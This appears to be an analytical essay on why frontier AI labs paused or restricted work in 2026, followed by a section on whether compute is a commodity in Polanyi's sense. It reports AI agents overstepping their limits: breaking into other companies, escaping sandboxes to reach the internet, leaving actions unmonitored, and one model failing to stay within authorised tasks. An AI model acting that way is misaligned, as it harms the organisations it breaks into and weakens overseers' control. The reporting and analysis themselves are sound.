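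An Anthropic executive defended the change by pointing to competitors who were racing ahead, so the commercial reason is on record. A link to government pressure is guesswork. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum about military uses of Claude, but the Pentagon wanted changes to permitted uses, not to training, and Anthropic had presumably been rewriting the policy for some time. Norms did little to protect the pledge, because most other labs' frameworks contained only vague wording about pauses, and Anthropic could drop its promise without falling below what its rivals had promised.

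In his essay of 30 November, Amodei gives another condition, writing that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under the 2023 policy, an outsider with enough access could have compared a model's test results with the company's safeguards and said that a pause was due, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell when its leaders have changed their minds about whether safe AI is possible.

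### The delay of November 2026

The same essay disclosed that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on LessWrong. Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment. Amodei wrote that there had been no incident and no credible concern about one. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI's website.

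Version 3.0 probably did not require Anthropic to wait. Amodei writes that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company had no obvious lead. Investors who read its prospectus also had little reason to expect a delay. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but wanted any other slowdown to cover the whole industry. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down alone. This does not strictly conflict with the position Mowshowitz described, because a six-week wait for better security is a smaller step than an industry-wide limit on speed. Amodei says only that the company decided this "recently", so the decision may have come before or after the share sale.

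Six weeks is a considerable delay. If the leading American labs are three months apart, it is nearly half the gap. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about three months at the old pace. But Anthropic does not lose all of that progress, because it can keep improving and selling its existing models.

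The financial cost is unknown and could at first be negative. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which the company attributed mainly to spending $5 billion on extra compute at short notice. If Anthropic had already reserved chips for pretraining, it could use them to serve customers in the meantime and buy less compute at short notice.

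One commenter on LessWrong asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and be about to spend its time and compute on the later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause, and a third pointed to staff transfers. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in recent months the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers are better evidence that the delay was sincere than its date is, because taking that many people off model-building sacrifices some of their work, while a lab gives up nothing by presenting a gap in its schedule as a precaution.

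Anthropic was under strong pressure from people who care about safety. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. A few days later, as the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Nolan connects Amodei's proposal for a waiting period between models to these concerns. They plausibly influenced the delay too, but Amodei did not give them as a reason.

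There is no sign that officials asked for the delay, but Amodei did have a political purpose. He describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects a law may want to show lawmakers that its proposals are workable.

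Anthropic had commercial reasons both to hurry and to wait. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had about 13% of business spending on AI, against 8% for Anthropic's flagship, Claude Fable, according to data from the payments company Ramp. That gap was a reason to hurry. But Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, so it could afford to wait, and better security also protected its main product.

### Did investors reward the delay?

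Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45. According to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*, this added about $190 billion to the company's market value. Too much else happened that day to conclude that the delay caused the rise. If it did, investors may want more caution than labs assume, and managers who shorten tests to please them are making a mistake.

The shares had already begun to recover when Lotz's report on the essay appeared on Monday. By the close on Friday the 27th, they had risen 24% from their low of $73.85 on 25 November. Before the market opened on Monday, about a quarter of an hour before Lotz's report, EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that they were up by another 3% or more.

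The index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its indices at the close of trading that same Monday, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic войдет в индекс Nasdaq 100* (2026). Funds that track those indices have to buy the shares, whatever their managers think of a training delay. Investors had also heard rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption, and some speculated that November's revenue had exceeded expectations.

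Anthropic's shares rose another 8.3% on 3 December, when Nasdaq announced that they would join the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on that exchange. Nobody can simply subtract the effect of the index. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined it. Financial economists usually estimate the effect of an announcement by comparing the day's price change with how the share normally moves, but Anthropic had been trading for less than two weeks, so it had no normal pattern to compare against.

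Even if the essay did move the price, investors may have liked something in it other than caution. They could have been glad that Anthropic was protecting its weights from theft, or hoped for a law that would slow its rivals. Some may have inferred from Anthropic's worry about its next model that the model was very capable. We can conclude only that the delay did not alarm investors enough to outweigh the day's other news.

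### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI's agents acted outside their authority in several incidents, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July. After these incidents, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

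In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It covered reinforcement learning and "internal inference" (running the most advanced models inside the company), so OpenAI's researchers couldn't use their best models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during the pause, and Google presented its new flagship the day before it ended.

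OpenAI gave a technical explanation for resuming training on 1 October, though the timing could suggest that it was worried about Google. It had set teams of AI agents to break out of their closed environments. The agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions before it resumed training. It said its tests had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a way that takes more skill.

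OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's word that its 11-day pause was long enough.

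On 28 September, during the pause, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. OpenAI lost the new model's October sales, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra. It also avoided selling an agent that might exceed its permissions, which few companies would want. Researchers worried about control and managers worried about customers could therefore have reached the same decision.

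Government pressure on OpenAI is harder to trace. After the June export order, OpenAI might have feared similar treatment, but President Trump opposed a slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put off its share sale while it continued its safety work. Without a share sale to prepare for, OpenAI's managers had less reason to fear bad news, although existing investors still expected growth.

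### Google's restricted start

Google had more commercial reason to hurry than either of its rivals. In July it was still testing its planned flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, with partners, and The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* described Google as losing ground to OpenAI, Anthropic and even Meta. Google later dropped that model. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that investors were concerned about the delay and a leadership reshuffle at DeepMind.

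Google unveiled the replacement, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, but only a small group could use it, through the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had introduced this limited programme for governments and trusted partners four weeks earlier. Google lifted Argon's usual cybersecurity restrictions for these users so that they could look for flaws in their own systems.

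In mid-October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and subscribers to its two premium plans, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. The cheaper plan costs $20 a month in the United States. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* adds that people who used Gemini for free still had no access. Google's introductory price for developers was a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's list price, which suggests the company was eager to win customers back. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* also describes the release as an attempt to recover lost ground.

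Three more Gemini 4 models followed in November. *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (Google, 2026) calls one of them, Carbon, Google's most powerful model for long projects and says that developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers can use it. Another, Neon, went to developers and paying subscribers. Google planned to give the Fairwind members a separate version for cybersecurity, according to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*. Google had held back the whole Argon model for two weeks, but it sold the general Neon model and kept only the cybersecurity version for vetted users.

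Argon's restricted start probably lost Google some sales but barely slowed its research. Thousands of its employees were already using the model, and Google says they wrote more code with it and undid fewer changes. The company had also announced at the outset that paying customers would get access next. *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, says Google had delayed the broader release over concerns about misuse. That delay may have been a planned first stage, which would be weaker evidence of sacrifice than an unplanned delay.

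Google was being more careful than it had been in the past. In March 2025 it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that critics said it had promised to governments (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). That November it put Gemini 3 into its search engine on launch day, the first time it had done so with a new model, according to Newsmax's *Google Launches Gemini 3, Embeds It to Search* (2025).

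Several things had changed by the time Google launched Argon. Google was taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access to models, and it had seen what the June export order did to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had already limited access to models with strong hacking abilities, so restricted launches were becoming normal. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google had disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Argon could also find and repair serious software flaws by itself, which made it more dangerous than Gemini 3 if misused.

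### The decisions side by side

The table separates pressures that sources describe from those inferred only from timing or circumstances. Even a documented pressure may not have affected the decision.

| Decision | Main cost | Commercial pressure | Government pressure | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Its strictest public promise | Documented: an executive cited competitors | Inferred: the Pentagon dispute peaked that week | Inferred: rivals had promised less |
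| Anthropic delays pretraining (November 2026) | At least six weeks, and the work of more than 100 staff | Documented: close rivals, a reason to hurry. Inferred: fresh capital made waiting easier | Documented: Amodei wanted to influence legislation | Documented: protests, departures and public criticism |
| OpenAI pauses training (August and September 2026) | About two weeks, then 11 days | Inferred: fear of lawsuits and lost customers | Inferred: fear of an order like the one in June | Documented: outside reviewers found weak controls |
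| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | The planned October launch | Inferred: customers want agents that respect limits | Inferred: fear of official intervention | Documented: its researchers raised concerns |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon (September–October 2026) | About two weeks of wider sales | Documented: lost ground and worried investors, reasons to hurry | Documented: a voluntary US process before release | Inferred: rivals had restricted similar models |

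### Which explanation predicts these decisions best?

The pure competition model predicts that labs in similar positions will make similar decisions. By October the three companies had models of similar capability. Engadget reports that Google's Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of benchmark results. Anthropic's latest models were in the same range. Yet Anthropic delayed training without an incident to prompt it, OpenAI stopped training after an incident, and Google limited a release. Google had disclosed break-ins by its model, but there is no public sign that it paused training.

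A defender of the model can reasonably answer that the labs' positions were less similar than their benchmark scores. OpenAI had the most serious incidents, so it had the most to lose from another. Google sells cloud and security services to many of the organisations in the Fairwind Program, so a restricted start was partly a sales campaign. These differences do much less to explain Google's change over time. The model predicts that a lab will become less careful when it falls behind, but Google became more careful about its launches as it fell behind between 2025 and 2026.

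Competition is a better predictor of how long a lab will wait. OpenAI's longer training pause lasted two weeks, Google's restricted stage lasted about as long, and Anthropic's delay was initially six weeks. All three companies kept selling their existing models. OpenAI did not wait for outsiders to confirm its repairs, though a lab that cared only about safety presumably would have.

Leaders' values may not explain these decisions, because labs acted differently under the same leader. Amodei ran Anthropic both when it dropped its pledge in February and when it delayed training in November. Sam Altman declared a "code red" over Gemini 3 in December 2025, then paused training twice the following year. Both could have done this without changing their values. One of the LessWrong commenters suggests that Amodei has always wanted Anthropic to go neither too fast nor slower than everyone else.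 If so, his values were the same in February and November, and something else must explain why the decisions differed.

Google DeepMind's leadership changed before Argon, so new managers with different priorities could explain some of the new caution. To find out, we would need to know who proposed the restricted start and whether that person had argued for one before.

Embeddedness predicts that a lab's decisions will change when officials, staff or other labs change what they expect. Google's decisions fit this well. Between Gemini 3 and Argon, officials began to ask for early access to models and other labs began to restrict access to theirs, and Google gave officials early access and restricted its model. Anthropic's decisions fit fairly well. It recruits many of its researchers from the AI safety community, so losing that community's trust would hurt it more than it would hurt Google,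 and it made the more expensive concession. However, the share sale had left Anthropic with no immediate worry about money, so a competition model could also explain the delay.

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence for any one explanation over the others. A company whose agents have broken into other people's systems has reason to pause whether it wants to protect its revenue, follow its leader's conscience or respond to outsiders. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is a little more informative because researchers seem to have influenced it, but managers may also have had commercial doubts about the model.

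On balance, embeddedness best predicts what Google and Anthropic changed, and competition best predicts how little time they gave up. This judgement is tentative, partly because none of the three explanations accounts for what the models can do. A model that can break into computer networks calls for more care than one that cannot, so any sensible company might have become more careful between 2025 and 2026. But if that were the whole explanation, labs with equally capable models should have taken similar precautions.

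The evidence is also weak because most of it comes from the companies themselves. Amodei describes his own company's delay, OpenAI reports the results of its own tests, and Google explains its own launch. Companies also tend to announce when they have held something back, but seldom when they considered doing so and decided against it. The cases therefore probably make labs look more cautious than they are. The main exceptions to this self-reporting are the METR and Redwood review and the reporters' inquiry about Gemini, which both revealed less flattering facts about the companies.

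### How the pressures affect one another

An incident can give a lab commercial and legal reasons to follow a norm. Labs already agreed that they should be able to control their own agents, but a lab with weak controls lost little as long as nothing went wrong. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations could complain to a regulator, sue or buy from someone else. OpenAI's researchers also had a much stronger argument for holding back GPT-6.1 than they would have had a year earlier.

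This works only if people hear about the incident and care about it. Google's break-ins put no outside pressure on the company between May and September because the public did not know about them. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that we tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. He suggested judging AI companies as we judge airlines, on avoiding crashes as well as being on time. If customers did that, a pause for repairs would hurt a lab's reputation less than a new model that escaped.

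A government threat can make restraint a sensible business decision. The June export order kept Anthropic's two best models off the market for 18 days, while Google's restricted start lasted about 14. Counting only lost days, Google's wait would be worthwhile only if it prevented an 18-day ban that was at least 78% likely. But an order also takes away a product that customers have already built into their work, and nobody knows in advance how long it will last. Waiting let Google choose its own dates and keep its most important government users happy. A company that weighs these factors would find the wait justified by a much smaller chance of an order.

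Officials can also push labs not to slow down. The White House did not want American labs to lose their lead over China, and Amodei gives the same fear as a reason not to stop. A lab that expects praise for giving officials early access and criticism for slowing its training will tend to give them access and keep training.

Pausing can set a company back less if a rival pauses too. The LessWrong commenter who defended Amodei illustrated his reasoning with rough odds. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic reaches the most powerful systems first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. Now suppose a delay would raise the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic is first to 90%, but cut its chance of being first to 30%. The overall chance would fall slightly, to 69%, so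 the delay would not be worth it. If the rival delayed for just as long, Anthropic's chance of being first would stay at 50% and the overall chance of a good outcome would rise to 75%, even if the rival's system became no safer.

The same commenter noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn as Anthropic was now giving up. This may have made Anthropic's delay easier to accept. But OpenAI had been training again since 1 October, and Google released three models in November, so Anthropic could not count on either to wait. Antitrust law makes it risky for the labs to agree on a joint delay, but they can read one another's announcements. If OpenAI and Google believed Amodei, they knew from 30 November that Anthropic would not start pretraining before January, and that a few more weeks of tests would put them at less of a competitive disadvantage than usual.

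## Is compute a commodity like land, labour or money?

Anthropic had to keep paying for its chips when it postponed pretraining in November 2026. It gets most of its compute from other companies, often under multi-year contracts, and people in the compute business now talk about it much as traders talk about oil. CME Group (2026), which runs large futures exchanges, wants to turn compute into "a standardized, tradable commodity". Compute is mostly produced for sale, which was Polanyi's test for a commodity, so it differs from land, labour and money. But it takes a great deal of land and power, a few companies supply most of it, and governments decide who may buy the best chips. Compute contracts can also put pressure on a lab's safety decisions, though less directly than the size of the bills suggests.

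### Polanyi's three fictitious commodities

In *The Self-Regulating Market and the Fictitious Commodities*, a chapter of *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi defined a commodity as an object produced for sale on a market. Weavers, for example, make more cloth when its price rises and less when it falls. A market can regulate a whole economy only if everything industry needs responds to prices in this way, including land, labour and money. Nobody produces those three for sale, so Polanyi called them fictitious commodities. He accepted that people bought and sold them, but he thought it was a fiction that a society could leave them to the market as it left cloth.

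| | Why it is not a true commodity | Harm he expected if the market alone ruled it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | It is part of human life, and people do not live in order to supply it | Hunger, crime and the collapse of communities | Factory and social laws |
| Land | It is another name for nature, which nobody made | Polluted rivers, ruined landscapes and lost farmland | Land laws and farm tariffs |
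| Money | It is a token of purchasing power that banks or governments create | Shortages and surpluses that ruin sound businesses | Central banking |

A family may go hungry when a mill owner leaves a weaver idle, whereas an idle loom is only wasted equipment. Laws therefore prohibited some bargains between workers and employers. Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847, for example, limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills, regardless of what they and their employers had agreed.

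The harm from treating money as a commodity is less obvious. Under the gold standard, prices could fall just because money was scarce. Suppose a mill sells cloth for £1,000 a month and owes £900 in wages, rent and interest. If prices fall by a fifth and its costs stay the same, it takes in £800 and soon goes bankrupt, although it works as efficiently as ever. Central banks tried to prevent such failures by managing the money supply. Polanyi found it paradoxical that capitalist production itself needed shelter from the market.

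In Polanyi's double movement, markets in genuine commodities spread across the world while countries restricted the markets in land, labour and money. Most of the pressure for restrictions came from workers and landowners, because they felt the damage first. The trading classes, Polanyi wrote, had "no organ to sense the dangers", since a ruined neighbourhood does not show up in a merchant's profits.

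Some of Polanyi's history now looks wrong, because historians have found busy markets in land and wage labour in medieval England, centuries before the break he described. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, whose criticism Grabher discusses, objects to his picture of a dangerous economy attacking a safe society. She argues that markets have freed some people from oppressive masters and families, and that a society that protects itself may be racist, sexist or hostile to outsiders. In *Getting Polanyi Right*, Burlamaqui (2025) admires the idea of fictitious commodities as a moral diagnosis but thinks Polanyi's analysis was weaker than his moral intuition.

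Another problem is that Polanyi's definition of a genuine commodity depends on why people produce something, but the harm it does may not depend on that. A pesticide made for sale is as genuine a commodity as cloth, and it can still poison a river. So even if compute meets the definition, it doesn't follow that companies can safely buy and sell it without restrictions.

Later writers have added to his list. The sociologist Bob Jessop argued in 2007 that knowledge is a fictitious commodity, because people develop it largely from shared knowledge and it becomes scarce only when the law lets someone own it. Others have argued much the same about personal data, which people produce by going about their lives. Grabher prefers to treat the data that platforms collect as an asset, which a company can hold for income without selling it.

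### Chips, land and power

Nvidia makes chips to sell, and cloud companies build data centres to rent out the chips by the hour. If the price of compute rises, they have a reason to build more, although a new data centre can take years. Compute therefore meets Polanyi's definition of a commodity much better than land does.

Companies build some compute for their own use rather than for sale. SpaceX trains its own Grok models in its Colossus II data centre and rents capacity there and in the first Colossus to Anthropic, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google also uses many of its own chips for its own models. Capacity that a company builds for its own use is not a commodity in Polanyi's sense until the company decides to sell it. The distinction matters little for supply, because SpaceX can build another data centre whatever it intended the last one for, which is not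 possible with natural resources such as rivers.

Compute also requires land, power and water. The first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). At 300 megawatts, it would use about as much electricity as 250,000 American homes. Many data centres also evaporate water to cool their chips.

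A new data centre may need a larger grid connection or another power station, and someone has to pay for them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting such large users. Like cloth in the England Polanyi described, compute is a genuine commodity whose producers depend on fictitious ones, such as land. The harms he associated with land can therefore appear wherever companies build data centres.

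### How standard is an hour of compute?

Hours of compute are less interchangeable than tonnes of wheat of the same grade. Nvidia's B200 chip is newer and faster than its H100, and even two identical chips may differ in usefulness depending on what they are connected to.

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections and are usually in one place. Suppose a training run takes 7.2 million chip-hours. A lab with 10,000 linked chips can finish it in 30 days, but a lab with 500 would need 600 days, by which time the model would be out of date. Answering customers is less demanding because a small group of chips can handle each request.

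The type of chip also limits who can use it. Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with help from the chip company Broadcom. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers have software for them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, doubts that compute is ready to trade like older commodities. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) gives the preliminary view that compute may not yet be standard enough or trade often enough, and that one unit may not easily replace another. Prices vary with the provider, region and contract terms.

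### Prices, indices and futures at the end of 2026

Companies can rent chips at short notice, and the data company Silicon Data publishes daily indices of the hourly price for several types of chip. But most of the money is spent through private deals. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said in CME Group's announcement that two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same capacity without knowing it. She sells price data, so she has a commercial interest in saying this, but the CFTC has a similar impression.

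In August CME Group announced two futures contracts, one on a month's rent of an H100 and one on a month's rent of a B200. A lab can use them to fix its rental costs in advance. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a lab expects to need one for 720 hours next spring. It buys a contract at $2. If the price rises to $3, the lab pays $720 more for the chip but gains $720 on the contract. If the price falls to $1, it saves $720 on the chip but loses $720 on the contract.

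CME hoped to start trading compute futures on 5 October, but the CFTC asked for public comments instead. CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained that the review was taking so long when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Campbell reported in September that approval would not come in time (*Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). By 29 October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Two other exchanges, ICE and Architect, are developing their own contracts (finanzen.at, 2026, *CME startet Compute-Futures*).

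The CFTC worries mainly about manipulation. Some price indices rely on rates that compute suppliers post themselves. A supplier that had bet on higher prices could raise its posted rate, or hold capacity back, on the days used to calculate the bet's payout. Such manipulation is easier when a market has few sellers.

Compute is also impossible to store. If oil for delivery in six months costs much more than oil today, traders can buy oil now, store it and deliver it later, which keeps the two prices from differing too much. Nobody can do this with an hour on a chip. *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, by 杨, mentions research which found that the usual formulas for pricing commodity futures do not work for compute for this reason. The CFTC compares compute with electricity, which also has to be used more or less as it is produced.

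Compute futures would give AI companies some of the protection from the market that Polanyi described, although it would come from other traders rather than a central bank. But the CFTC expects most of these contracts to pay out in cash at first, so a lab that can't find 10,000 linked chips would get money and still be unable to do its training run.

A more standard market in compute could also affect safety. If its contracts allowed it, the lab in the earlier example might rent out chips it did not need during two extra months of testing, so the delay would cost less. But the renter might be a less careful competitor, and the extra chips would help it move faster. Nobody has much evidence yet about which effect would be larger.

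### A few suppliers and very long contracts

In a confidential draft of its prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute with six partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Until | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Not reported | Largely not, unless one side defaults |
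| Google | At least $111.1 billion | July 2033 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5 billion, later raised to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

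The first four suppliers account for about $414 billion, or 80% of the total. That share matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% of the total is non-cancellable or payable whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's commitments have since grown to roughly $900 billion.

Anthropic's contract with Amazon, for example, sets a minimum spend of $110 billion by April 2036. If Anthropic spends only $100 billion by then, it still owes Amazon the remaining $10 billion, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. The minimum averages about $917 million a month over ten years. If it applies only to the total, as press accounts suggest, Anthropic can make up for a month of low spending later, so a short pause need not cost it anything under this contract.

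Anthropic accepted these terms because it was short of compute and expected to remain so. It told investors that the growth of advanced AI would depend mainly on the supply of compute. When buyers are that worried about running out, the few companies that can supply them are in a strong position. Veni Dhir, an investor at ADP Ventures, told Observer that the suppliers would be the "biggest guaranteed winners" (*Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand*, 2026). They also take risks, because they have to build the capacity first.

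Some suppliers also lend Anthropic money on terms that reward growth. Mint reports that Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a certain amount of computing capacity. Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board, but Anthropic gets the money sooner if it expands faster.

Broadcom's terms depend more directly on revenue. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom, normally at 9% interest. The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News. The increase would cost about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. A safety delay that led Anthropic to miss those conditions would therefore make its debt more expensive, regardless of Broadcom's view of the delay.

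The total bill probably creates more pressure than any single clause. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. At its third-quarter pace, the company earns about $68 billion a year, so it has to keep growing to pay for compute it has already ordered.

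It also ordered much of this compute before anyone could know what the models trained on it could do. Executives who sign a contract that runs until 2033 are betting that they can keep finding safe and profitable uses for the chips. If a model in 2029 needs a year of safety work before anyone can use it, the payments will still be due.

This resembles the mill whose income falls while its costs stay fixed. To reassure lenders, Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying on one $63 billion equipment deal. If the equipment then sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom would pay the difference. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would owe $13.5 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns in the same report that such guarantees may protect individual lenders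 while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If several of these deals failed together, companies that dislike regulation might well ask the government for help.

### A rival who can take the chips back

The SpaceXAI contracts are more flexible for both sides. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can end each contract with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the earliest possible end dates are therefore around late April and late June.

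SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, owns a competing lab and called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in February. Three months later he agreed to sell Anthropic compute, which suggests the money mattered more to him than the quarrel. In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that the contract would not last beyond the middle of 2027. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Neither side is known to have given notice.

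Granovetter's point about dependent firms applies to Anthropic, whose managers might hesitate to annoy Musk while his data centres run a large share of their work. The lab's rigid contracts with Google and Amazon protect it better from this pressure, because neither side can easily withdraw. The clause that obliges a lab to pay for compute during a pause can also protect its supply when it makes an unpopular decision.

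### What do six weeks of compute cost?

Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month under the SpaceXAI contracts once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026, according to the prospectus quoted by Hindustan Times (2026). Six weeks at that rate is about $4.3 billion. Anyone who knew that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for at least six weeks might conclude that the delay cost that much, or more if they included its other suppliers.

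Delaying a training run does not add $4.3 billion to Anthropic's bills, because the company owes that money whether it trains a model or not. Researchers and paying customers can also use the chips until the run starts. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that customers want more than it can supply. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%.

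A simplified example shows the cost of a delay. A lab with a single cluster has 12 weeks of training to do and six weeks of work for customers. If it trains first, the new model is ready after week 12. If it serves customers first, the model is ready after week 18. Either way, the lab uses its chips for 18 weeks and pays the same rent. By waiting, the lab loses whatever the new model would have earned in those six weeks beyond what the old one earns, plus any help the new model would have given its researchers.

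If the chips did stand idle, $4.3 billion could understate the loss. Anthropic took in an average of $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. The last chips it rents may well earn less than that average, but a company with customers waiting loses more than the rent when it leaves chips unused. Unused chip hours can't be recovered, which is also true of a day's labour, but the comparison ends there because workers need an income to live.

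Long contracts therefore have little effect on a short pause and much more on a long one. A lab can usually find six weeks of other work for its chips. If it stopped training for a year, its existing models would fall behind, customers would leave, and its income would shrink while its bills stayed the same. Anthropic could give up the SpaceXAI capacity in that case, but not most of the rest. This may be one reason the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks rather than months, although no lab has said so.

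Inside a lab, compute is not really a commodity, because managers ration it among teams. Anthropic does not disclose how it makes these decisions. A delay frees compute for safety research only if managers choose to use it that way, and a customer who is ready to pay gives them a strong reason to use it for something else. A safety team usually cannot outcompete the product team for compute, so it depends on a promise from the company's leadership, like the one OpenAI failed to keep to its superalignment team.

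### Governments decide who may buy chips

In October 2022 the United States stopped American companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, to keep the chips from the Chinese military and slow China's progress in AI. Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the US government extended the limits to those chips too.

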